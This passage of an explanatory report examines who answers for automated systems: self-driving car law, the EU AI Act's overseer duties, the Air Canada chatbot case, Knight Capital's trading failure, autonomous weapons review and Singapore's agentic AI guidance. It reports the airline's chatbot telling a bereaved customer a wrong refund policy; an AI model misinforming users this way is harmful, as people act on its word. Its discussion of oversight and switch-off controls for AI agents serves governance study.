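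The user's legal responsibilities mostly depend on what the user can control. A user can't choose the gap to the car in front but can decide whether to park on a double yellow line.

The request to take over is called a transition demand. Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive it, and it must allow enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, alert the user again when the time runs out, and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

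### One journey, minute by minute

Suppose the whole Act is in force and Maya is driving to work in a car with two authorised features. One drives on motorways with a user-in-charge, and the other takes the empty car to a car park. The 30-second transition period in this example is invented, since the Act doesn't fix its length.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
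| 8:00 | Maya drives to the motorway | Maya |
| 8:15 | She switches on the motorway feature and opens a book | The self-driving entity |
| 8:25 | The car does 60 mph through roadworks with a 50 mph limit | The entity; Maya has committed no offence |
| 8:40:00 | The car detects fog ahead and gives her 30 seconds to take over | The entity |
| 8:40:20 | She takes the wheel, with the car too close to a lorry | Maya, though not for the gap the car left if she now drives competently |
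| 9:10 | She gets out at her office and sends the car to park itself | The entity, while the licensed operator must deal with any problems |
| 9:20 | The empty car breaks down across a hospital entrance | The operator must notice and respond; the entity answers if faulty driving put it there |

Now suppose Maya was asleep at 8:40. At 8:40:30 the car gives its final alert and her immunity ends. The car must still respond safely if she doesn't take over, perhaps by slowing down and stopping. If it does this properly but stops where stopping is illegal, she may be held responsible for the offence. If it swerves into another car because it responded badly to her failure to take over, she regains her immunity for what results.

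Maya has the burden of proving that she was the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. If she relies instead on the car's failure to cope safely, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence is likely to be the car's data, which the entity may hold. Regulations can require the entity to share data with public authorities and insurers, and a fair scheme would also give users access.

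At the handover, the Act comes closest to repeating the problem of the Uber safety driver. Maya doesn't have to watch the road, which is a great improvement, but after reading a book for 25 minutes she has to become a competent driver within a fixed time. If that time is too short, the law will hold her responsible for something she can't do. The government included transition demands in a recent call for evidence.

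### If the entity disappears

A self-driving entity could go bankrupt while thousands of its cars are on the road. If the entity no longer exists, or the minister can no longer serve notices on it, the minister may suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the usual procedure, and the decision takes effect on publication. Owners would then have to drive the cars themselves. Someone who relies on the old authorisation keeps the immunity if they could not reasonably have known of the change.

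The minister may do this but is not required to. Until the minister acts, the cars remain authorised and their users immune, even if there is no company left to correct a fault or pay a penalty. The Act still treats a former entity as a regulated body for events that happened while it held the role, but this is of little use if the company has no assets. The requirement of good financial standing should make such cases rarer. When they occur, victims can still claim from the insurer, but the insurer then has nobody to sue.

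### What is in force in December 2026

The 2018 insurance law is the only part of the scheme described so far that applies yet. Part 1, which contains the self-driving test, authorisation, entities, operators and sanctions, is not in force, so no company in Britain is an authorised self-driving entity. The user's immunity and the new driving offences in sections 46 to 54 are not in force either. The minister can't authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect. They were still a draft in September, when ITS UK, an industry association, supported them as a foundation for regulation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

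Some smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act are already in force. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software since 1 January 2026. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies will not be able to market a vehicle to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. This rule supports the rest of the scheme, because drivers who misunderstand what their car can do will also misunderstand who is responsible for it.

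The permit scheme for automated passenger services, such as robotaxis, began on 15 May 2026. The Department for Transport's *Government response* explains that the scheme also covers vehicles on trial. A service can therefore start before any vehicles are authorised. But Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* shows that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not come into force in May.

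Power over permits is also divided unevenly. The government grants them, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) warns that this consent is the authority's only opportunity to influence the grant. The report came out in October, before any fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe. The Assembly wants the power to license these services transferred to the authority. Londoners will probably complain to Transport for London about a robotaxi that blocks a bus lane, whether or not the authority can stop the service.

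### The EU AI Act: duties by role

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on deployers of AI systems and on providers, who develop the systems or put their name on them. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and safety components in some regulated products. The Act doesn't require an official to license each system, and providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

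Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

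Article 26 requires the overseer to have authority, so a company that makes a recruiter the overseer of a screening tool but doesn't let the recruiter overrule it would break the law, even if the tool never made a mistake. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the means of exercising that authority. Together, the two articles come closer than the British Act to requiring that the person named has power over the system. However, the deployer chooses the overseer and doesn't have to give the name to any regulator. Sanctions for breaching these duties fall on the organisation, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the overseer doesn't face the personal liability that a nominated manager does in Britain.

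A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match may do the most harm.

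This rule creates diffusion under Naumov and Tao's test, but a second check may be worth it. Whether the check adds much depends on what the second person knows. Two officers who look at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, and the rule doesn't require them to have different information.

Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so these rules do not cover the payments agent. But if the firm started using the agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the design requirements itself.

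The original vendor must then cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. If it had, the firm has all of a provider's duties but may be unable to inspect or change the model. The firm's only effective power is to stop using the agent for recruitment, and the rule makes sense only if the firm knows about the rule before it starts using the agent that way.

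These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Even then, the AI Act will not give victims a general right to compensation, so they will have to rely on national law or on the EU's separate rules on defective products.

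### Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

A court can also find a responsible party when no law has named one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy, posted on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel.

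In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

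The decision doesn't bind other courts. The case was easy because one company ran the website, wrote the policy and kept the money, so the tribunal didn't have to ask who had built the chatbot or who at the airline should have checked it. Even so, it took about 15 months to establish that the airline was responsible for its own website.

California has since ruled out a version of this argument by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. In the payments example, neither the firm nor the vendor could escape liability for a loss by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

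AB 316 creates no new duty, however, and the claimant still has to prove every other part of the case. Defendants may also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm can therefore argue that the vendor shipped a faulty update, and the vendor can argue that the firm never checked new bank details. This is known as the problem of many hands. A defendant may even argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument is very close to the excuse the statute prohibits, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

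### What each law leaves to the courts

| Law | Settled before the system acts | Power of the responsible party | Left to courts and tribunals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act, once in force | A named company for each vehicle, and when it answers instead of the user | Should be able to correct the vehicle, subject to the regulations | Disputed facts, appeals, and insurers' claims against those at fault |
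| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | The duties of providers and deployers, including the choice of overseers | Overseers must have authority and a means of stopping the system | Disputes over who has become the provider, and most compensation |
| AB 316 | Only that autonomy is no defence | None required | Duty, fault, causation and each party's share |
| *Moffatt* | Nothing specific to the chatbot | The airline controlled its own website | Whether the airline had to answer at all |

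The British approach gives the most certainty, but it suits cars better than office software. Officials can describe where a type of car will drive and which switch starts it, and relatively few companies make such cars. A finance manager can give a payments agent a new task by typing a sentence, and no regulator could authorise every such change in advance. The AI Act avoids this difficulty by regulating uses instead of individual systems, but it leaves out any use that isn't on its list.

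The payments agent is one of the systems these laws leave out. None of them would require the firm to give a regulator anyone's name before running it. If the agent paid a forged invoice, a court would have to start with the facts and whatever the firm and its vendor had written down.

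## Named individuals in automated trading and autonomous weapons

Stock exchanges and armies use machines that act too fast for anyone to review each step, yet the rules for both place duties on particular people as well as on organisations. The chief executive of an American stockbroker must certify every year that the firm's automatic checks comply with the law. British banks must tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. In the US military, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, and commanders and operators have duties when they use them. None of these people can do much about a single trade or shot once the machine is running, so any power they have lies mostly in the limits they set beforehand.

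### Checks before every order

To trade on an American stock exchange, a firm must either be a member or go through one. Some brokers used to let customers send orders under the broker's own identifier and relied on those customers, or on outside suppliers, to run the risk checks. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule against this, *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, which requires every broker with access to an exchange to have controls that stop bad orders before they reach the market.

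The broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its system must reject any order that would exceed them. The system must also reject orders that are probably mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. Suppose a customer has a threshold of $5 million and has already used $4.8 million of it. If the customer's software sends an order for $300,000, the broker's system must reject it.

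A person chose the threshold, although nobody at the broker looks at that order. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) advises brokers to be ready to show why they picked a particular figure and how they make sure it remains suitable. Checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to execute an order, so manual checks are enough only when people handle the order by hand from start to finish.

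The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, meaning that it can monitor them directly and nobody else can adjust them during the trading day. A broker may buy the software from an outside supplier, but not from the customer whose orders it will check. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), which gives the reasons for the rule, raises the concern that customers would otherwise "police themselves". The one exception is that a broker can let another registered broker run some of the legal checks if that firm knows the final customer better, but the first broker is still responsible for them.

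A broker is responsible for the orders sent under its identifier and is the only party that can loosen the limits on them. This is much better than the arrangement in the payments firm, where the finance manager decides the agent's limit and only the administrator can change it. Engineers now build similar checks for the actions of AI agents.

The rule's last requirement is that the broker review its controls at least once a year and that its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, personally certify that the controls comply and that the review took place. Several firms asked the SEC to accept a signature from the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm instead. The SEC refused because it thought the risks were serious enough to need the most senior management's attention. It also hoped the requirement would make business and compliance staff talk to each other.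 A compliance officer probably knows more about the controls, but a chief executive can pay for new ones or stop a profitable system until they are in place.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

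Knight used an automatic router to send orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might split the order into ten smaller ones of 100 shares each. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

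In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

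At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 orders with the reused flag, which started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

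Senior staff could see almost immediately that a large position was building up. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute. Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

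### What was missing at Knight

The SEC's rule had been in force for about a year, and Knight had many controls, but few applied to the router and those that did could not stop it.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Reject mistaken or duplicate orders before they reach the market | Checks before the router, but nothing to compare the orders leaving it with those going in |
| Block orders that would take the firm over its capital threshold | A $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, with no automatic link to the sending of orders |
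| Adequate controls on new and unused software | No written procedure for the router, no second technician and no test of the old code |
| Procedures to guide staff in an emergency | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document that staff were still correcting in July 2012 |
| A regular review of whether the controls were effective | Mostly an inventory of existing controls and a check that they worked |
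| A yearly certificate of compliance from the chief executive | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The second row probably mattered most. Knight's position reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. If it grew at a steady rate, it passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second, and even an automatic firm-wide threshold of $200 million would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen that raised no alarm, did not display the limits and slowed down when trading was heavy. Whoever was watching had to remember each limit and notice that Knight had exceeded it.

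Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices on a live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. An SEC enforcement official said in the agency's announcement of the case that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned (SEC, 2013).

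The chief executive had signed the certificate in March 2012. The SEC found that the wording was a drafting error, that the chief executive hadn't noticed it and that he believed he was certifying full compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and they believed the same. If the wording had been correct, the certificate would have been untrue. All nine had relied on reviews that never covered whether the router could go wrong.

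Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, accept a censure and hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight was the only respondent, so the order imposed nothing on the chief executive, the technician or anyone else.

That was fair to the technician. Missing one server out of eight is an ordinary slip, and the firm should have had a second person to catch it. It is harder to say what the chief executive's duty achieved. The SEC had picked someone with real power over the outcome, since he could have ordered an automatic block at any time in the previous year. But a certificate records what its signer believes. It would have been more useful if he had first had to see the results of a test that deliberately made the router malfunction.

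### Britain's senior managers

British financial regulators try to establish which executive is responsible for each part of a firm before anything goes wrong. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and covered most regulated firms by 2021. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists for the regulator the parts of the business that person manages.

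The statement matters because it carries a legal duty. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. A manager who took those steps has not breached the duty, however bad the result. Managers may delegate work, but they must choose an appropriate person and supervise the work effectively. This rule assumes that a person will do the work, so it gives little guidance to a manager who hands it to software.

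An IT failure at the bank TSB led to one of the clearest applications of these rules. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the platform's supplier adequately. Abarca could not have repaired the platform himself on the day, but he could have demanded better evidence that the supplier was ready. The PRA therefore held him responsible for something within his power, whereas the certificate at Knight did not make anyone responsible in that way.

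What counts as reasonable steps for an AI system is much less clear. In October the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and its work testing AI with them. David Rundle (2026), a lawyer at BCLP, complains that the examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) do little to clarify what regulators expect. If he is right, a manager can't know in advance whether testing a supplier's model twice a year is enough. Some managers will refuse to use AI, and others will do the minimum and hope it is enough. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by listing a few steps it will always look for, such as a limit the software can't exceed and a way to switch it off.

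### What the reform would change

Britain is also making the regime lighter. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out changes to the law, and the two regulators published a first set of rule changes on 22 April 2026. Most of these took effect two days later, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR* (2026) reports that firms may now take up to six months to notify changes to statements of responsibilities. A bank could therefore transfer responsibility for its trading algorithms from one executive to another in January and tell the regulator in July. The new executive would have the duty from the start, but the regulator might contact the previous one until the bank notified it of the change.

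A bill introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May would go further. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains that the bill would repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and remove the certification part of the regime from the statute. That part requires firms to assess staff below the senior managers and certify them as fit for their jobs. On 22 October the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes reports that firms would still have to check that these employees are competent, and that the FCA expects annual savings of £229.9 million.

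These employees include people who approve trading algorithms for use or manage their monitoring. They are the nearest British equivalent to the people at Knight who could have noticed the missing server. If the proposals go through, a firm would still need someone to approve its algorithms, but no formal certificate would show who that was or that the firm had judged the person fit to do it.

Under the October proposals, some firms could also appoint certain senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. The FCA concedes that this could leave it with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, but points to the duty to take reasonable steps, which would remain, as a safeguard. That duty mainly allows the regulator to punish a manager after a breach, but a good manager needs to know beforehand what the job requires. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027,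 and the regulators hope to introduce the changes in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the bill.

### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile battery that shoots down incoming rockets by itself is autonomous in this sense, even if an operator can override it. A missile that homes in on a target a person has chosen is only semi-autonomous.

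The directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The judgment can come well before the shot, when a commander decides what kind of weapon to use, where, for how long and against what.

Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The reviewers have to be satisfied, among other things, that:

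- the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for new instructions;
- its design reduces the chance and the consequences of a failure, including interference by an enemy;
- realistic tests show, before fielding, that it works as intended;
- operators have training and controls that let them understand and direct it;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

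The senior reviewers have real power because they can refuse approval, but the review requirement has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one. Requiring all three officials to approve at each stage also spreads responsibility among them.

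People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which specify when troops may use force. An operator who sends a weapon into a city when it was approved only for the open sea would breach this duty. If a software fault made the weapon hit a civilian boat while the operator was using it exactly as trained, the operator probably would not be in breach, and the officials who accepted the tests would have more to answer for.

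The standard's main weakness is the word "appropriate". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the word has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility is sensible, since a gun that shoots down missiles has to react faster than one that fires at people. But neither a commander nor a military court can easily tell whether a particular level of judgment is enough. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". This directly affects responsibility because the definition determines which weapons the senior officials have to review. Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside it, even if the person accepts nearly every recommendation.

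### The directive in December 2026

The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of it into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the review process a legal requirement and oblige the department to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill would also encourage the military to use more of these weapons.

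The committee's text describes the powers a person must have in more detail than the directive does. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. Systems would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would also maintain a database of failures and near misses, and could not use autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These requirements will not bind the military unless Congress enacts them.

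Under one of the proposed duties, the Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the department's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so the office could end up answering for weapons it had too few testers to examine properly.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, dated 30 November, the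 defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

A single commander would make it easier to say who is responsible for training and supply, but could make responsibility for an attack less clear. As Vincent describes it, the command's mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces with industry, so an officer elsewhere may well order the attack. If a drone then hits the wrong target, the command and that officer could dispute whether the order or the drone was at fault. The department would do well to settle, before October, which of them can ground a faulty model and who must report the fault to whom. Delegating authority without a statute makes this more urgent, because the limits of the commander's power would then depend on internal documents.

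### The school at Minab

A deadly strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. Critics soon linked it to the Pentagon's growing use of AI to find targets. There appears to be no published official finding that AI selected or recommended the school, or that a particular person was responsible because of how they used AI. The strike therefore isn't proof that AI has made human responsibility meaningless or that human judgment worked.

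Investigators would have to establish several facts before assigning responsibility. If the building's entry in a target database was out of date, whoever maintained the entry had some control over the outcome. If software ranked the building as a target, its developers and testers may have had some too. The person who approved the strike could have refused it, but their responsibility depends on what information they had and how much time they had to check it. A commander may have decided how quickly everyone else had to work.

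Directive 3000.09 might not apply to such a case. If a person chose the target, the missile was not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if software recommended the target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI helps to identify targets and shortens the time to intervene. Critics say this concern extends beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

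### Whether command responsibility is enough

Those who think existing law is adequate can build on Himmelreich's view that superiors are responsible because they are in command. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. The United States has not joined the court, but its military has its own long tradition of holding commanders accountable. On this view, an officer who releases a drone over an area for an hour should answer for choosing both the area and the hour. Unlike Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, this responsibility doesn't depend on the officer's consent.

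The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because it makes commanders answer for crimes committed by other people, and a drone can't commit a crime. If no human subordinate committed one either, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the drone was criminal. That is usually possible only if the commander knew the drone was likely to hit civilians or, in some legal systems, was reckless about that risk. A commander who relied in good faith on an approved weapon would probably not be convicted. The military can still dismiss an officer for poor judgment without proving a crime.

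According to the argument from speed, a commander may lack effective control because decisions come too fast. Suppose an officer must review 120 recommended targets in an hour. That leaves 30 seconds for each, barely enough to look at a photograph of a building and not enough to find out whether its use has since changed. The officer has the authority to refuse any strike, but refusing them all would halt the operation, and the officer has no independent way to tell which to refuse. A court that held the officer responsible for a wrong target would be assuming that the officer knew enough to justify approving it.

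Knight's losses only partly support this argument. Senior staff saw the position growing from the opening bell but still needed 45 minutes to stop it, so watching the system did not give them control over it. The people who had spent a year deciding which controls to install did have control, and the speed of the market was a reason for them to install better ones. Speed takes power away from the person at the end of the process, but someone further up usually chose that speed. A commander who decides how many targets one officer must approve in an hour has control in the same way as the people who chose Knight's controls.

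The argument for command responsibility therefore holds if it applies to that earlier choice, but not if the armed forces use it to blame the officer who pressed the button. The trading model is of limited help, however. A broker's computer can always tell correctly whether an order exceeds a dollar threshold, but when a weapon compares coordinates with a list of protected sites, the check will protect a school only if somebody has put the school on the list.

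## Naming an owner for an AI agent inside an organisation

A company usually has to answer to outsiders for what its AI agent does, but someone inside has to set the agent's limits, watch it and switch it off. Few laws make a company decide who that is, apart from the EU's rules on overseers for high-risk systems. The Singaporean regulator IMDA has published some of the most detailed guidance on how to decide.

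Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework in Davos in January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance and stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable". IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, which covers the January version, says that compliance is voluntary but that organisations are legally accountable for their agents whether or not they comply. A court could still treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

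### Four groups with different duties

IMDA divides the work among four groups, and presents the division as an illustration that each organisation should adapt.

| Group | Main duties | In the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision-makers, such as directors and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data and routes for escalating problems | The board allows an agent to pay invoices; the finance manager sets the $10,000 limit |
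| Product teams | Design, test, release in stages, monitor, and teach users | The vendor designs the agent; nobody at the firm has clearly taken on the rest |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set basic safeguards, look for likely attacks and test defences against them | IT security decides who may change the gateway's settings |
| Users | Follow the rules, attend training and report faults | Accounts staff report payments that look wrong |

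The second row shows a common problem for firms that buy an agent. They have no product team for it, so they may assume the vendor is testing and monitoring it, while the vendor assumes each customer is doing so. The firm has to give those duties to someone on its own staff or pay the vendor to perform them.

Assigning a duty to a group also leaves open who in the group will perform it. IMDA tells organisations to decide whether the risk that remains after all precautions is tolerable, but doesn't assign that decision to any of the four groups.

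### Tying each agent to someone

IMDA says an organisation should give each agent its own identity and tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A central system should issue the identities and track them along with their permissions, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove the agents it no longer needs. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

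The firm would do best to record a post, the person who currently holds it and the department that will pay if something goes wrong. A department has a budget and remains when employees resign, but a supplier who telephones it may reach nobody who knows about the agent. A named user is easy to find, but may be only the employee who typed the request. A supervising agent can't itself be held responsible for a loss, so tying a sub-agent to it helps only if someone can trace the chain up to a person or department.

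### How PwC and Dayos divide the work

PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. In the case study that IMDA published, PwC divides responsibility for them as follows:

- The use case owner confirms that the application meets a legitimate business need, ensures that people oversee it and remains accountable for its responsible use.
- The technology risk team helps to assess risks and advises on controls, such as access rights.
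- The AI Factory, an internal development group, builds and monitors the application and manages changes to the underlying model.
- Users and subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

This allocation improves on the four general groups because one party is accountable for the whole application. If a report contains an invented figure, the reviewer may blame the model and the developers may blame the reviewer, but the use case owner has to explain why the arrangement failed. But the allocation doesn't expressly give the owner the power to switch the application off or reject a new model, and the risk team only advises. That may be acceptable for first drafts, which a specialist can correct, but the owner of a payments agent needs both powers.

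Dayos, a Singapore automation company, divides responsibility by type of task. It replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent that reads every internal request. Before launching the agent, Dayos scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
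| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the list of ledger accounts, failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a solution and a qualified engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work without the agent |

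Of 1,000 tickets, engineers therefore review 300 proposals and handle 100 tickets themselves. A designated reviewer also audits a sample of tier 1 decisions biweekly. This gives people time to examine the most important decisions and makes clear who owns each one.

Mistakes in tier 1 can do lasting damage, although Dayos reasons that they can't because every action is reversible. If the agent gives someone access to the salary files by mistake, that person will still know any salaries they read before the access was withdrawn. The employee who confirms the solution is a poor check because they are also the one who wanted the access. Somebody has to decide when an "access request" is really a change to permissions and belongs in tier 3, and that person has more influence over the risk than the reviewer who sees a sample afterwards.

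### Who may accept the remaining risk

Wang and Liu offer an answer to the question IMDA leaves open. Their responsibility anchor is whoever has formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk. An agent or the person who runs it can propose a software change, but producing the change does not give either of them the right to accept it.

Their example is an online shop whose order system uses the status "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for orders that close because nobody paid in time. An agent can quickly add a new status, "expired", for the second group. The harder question is what should happen if a payment arrives just after an order expires. The engineer who ran the agent may have no authority to decide that, because the answer affects refunds and accounts. If separate people are in charge of orders and payments, both must accept the change:

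accepted = passes the engineering checks AND every required anchor accepts

If the person in charge of orders accepts a change but the person in charge of payments hasn't decided, the change waits. If nobody validly holds the payments role, the change fails the engineering checks themselves, however good the code is. Adding people or agents doesn't change these rules. A founder who goes from one coding agent to 20 is still the only anchor, while two engineers can be two anchors if neither can overrule the other.

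Likewise, a finance manager may be entitled to run the payments agent every day but not to accept the risk of running it. Suppose the company normally discovers forged invoices after a month, when the real suppliers complain. At $10,000 a day, the agent could lose up to $200,000 in 20 working days. Company policy may let the manager spend that much on genuine bills but require the finance director to approve any risk of losing more than $50,000.

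Wang and Liu advise finding the anchor by comparing the formal rules, the permissions built into the software and what people actually do, rather than relying on job titles. At the payments firm, they might find that the administrator regularly raises the manager's limit at the end of the month because accounts staff ask. Wang and Liu would record the conflict and treat the firm as having no valid way to accept the risk until it resolves the conflict. That would delay a lot of work in most companies, but it is a reasonable rule for software that spends money.

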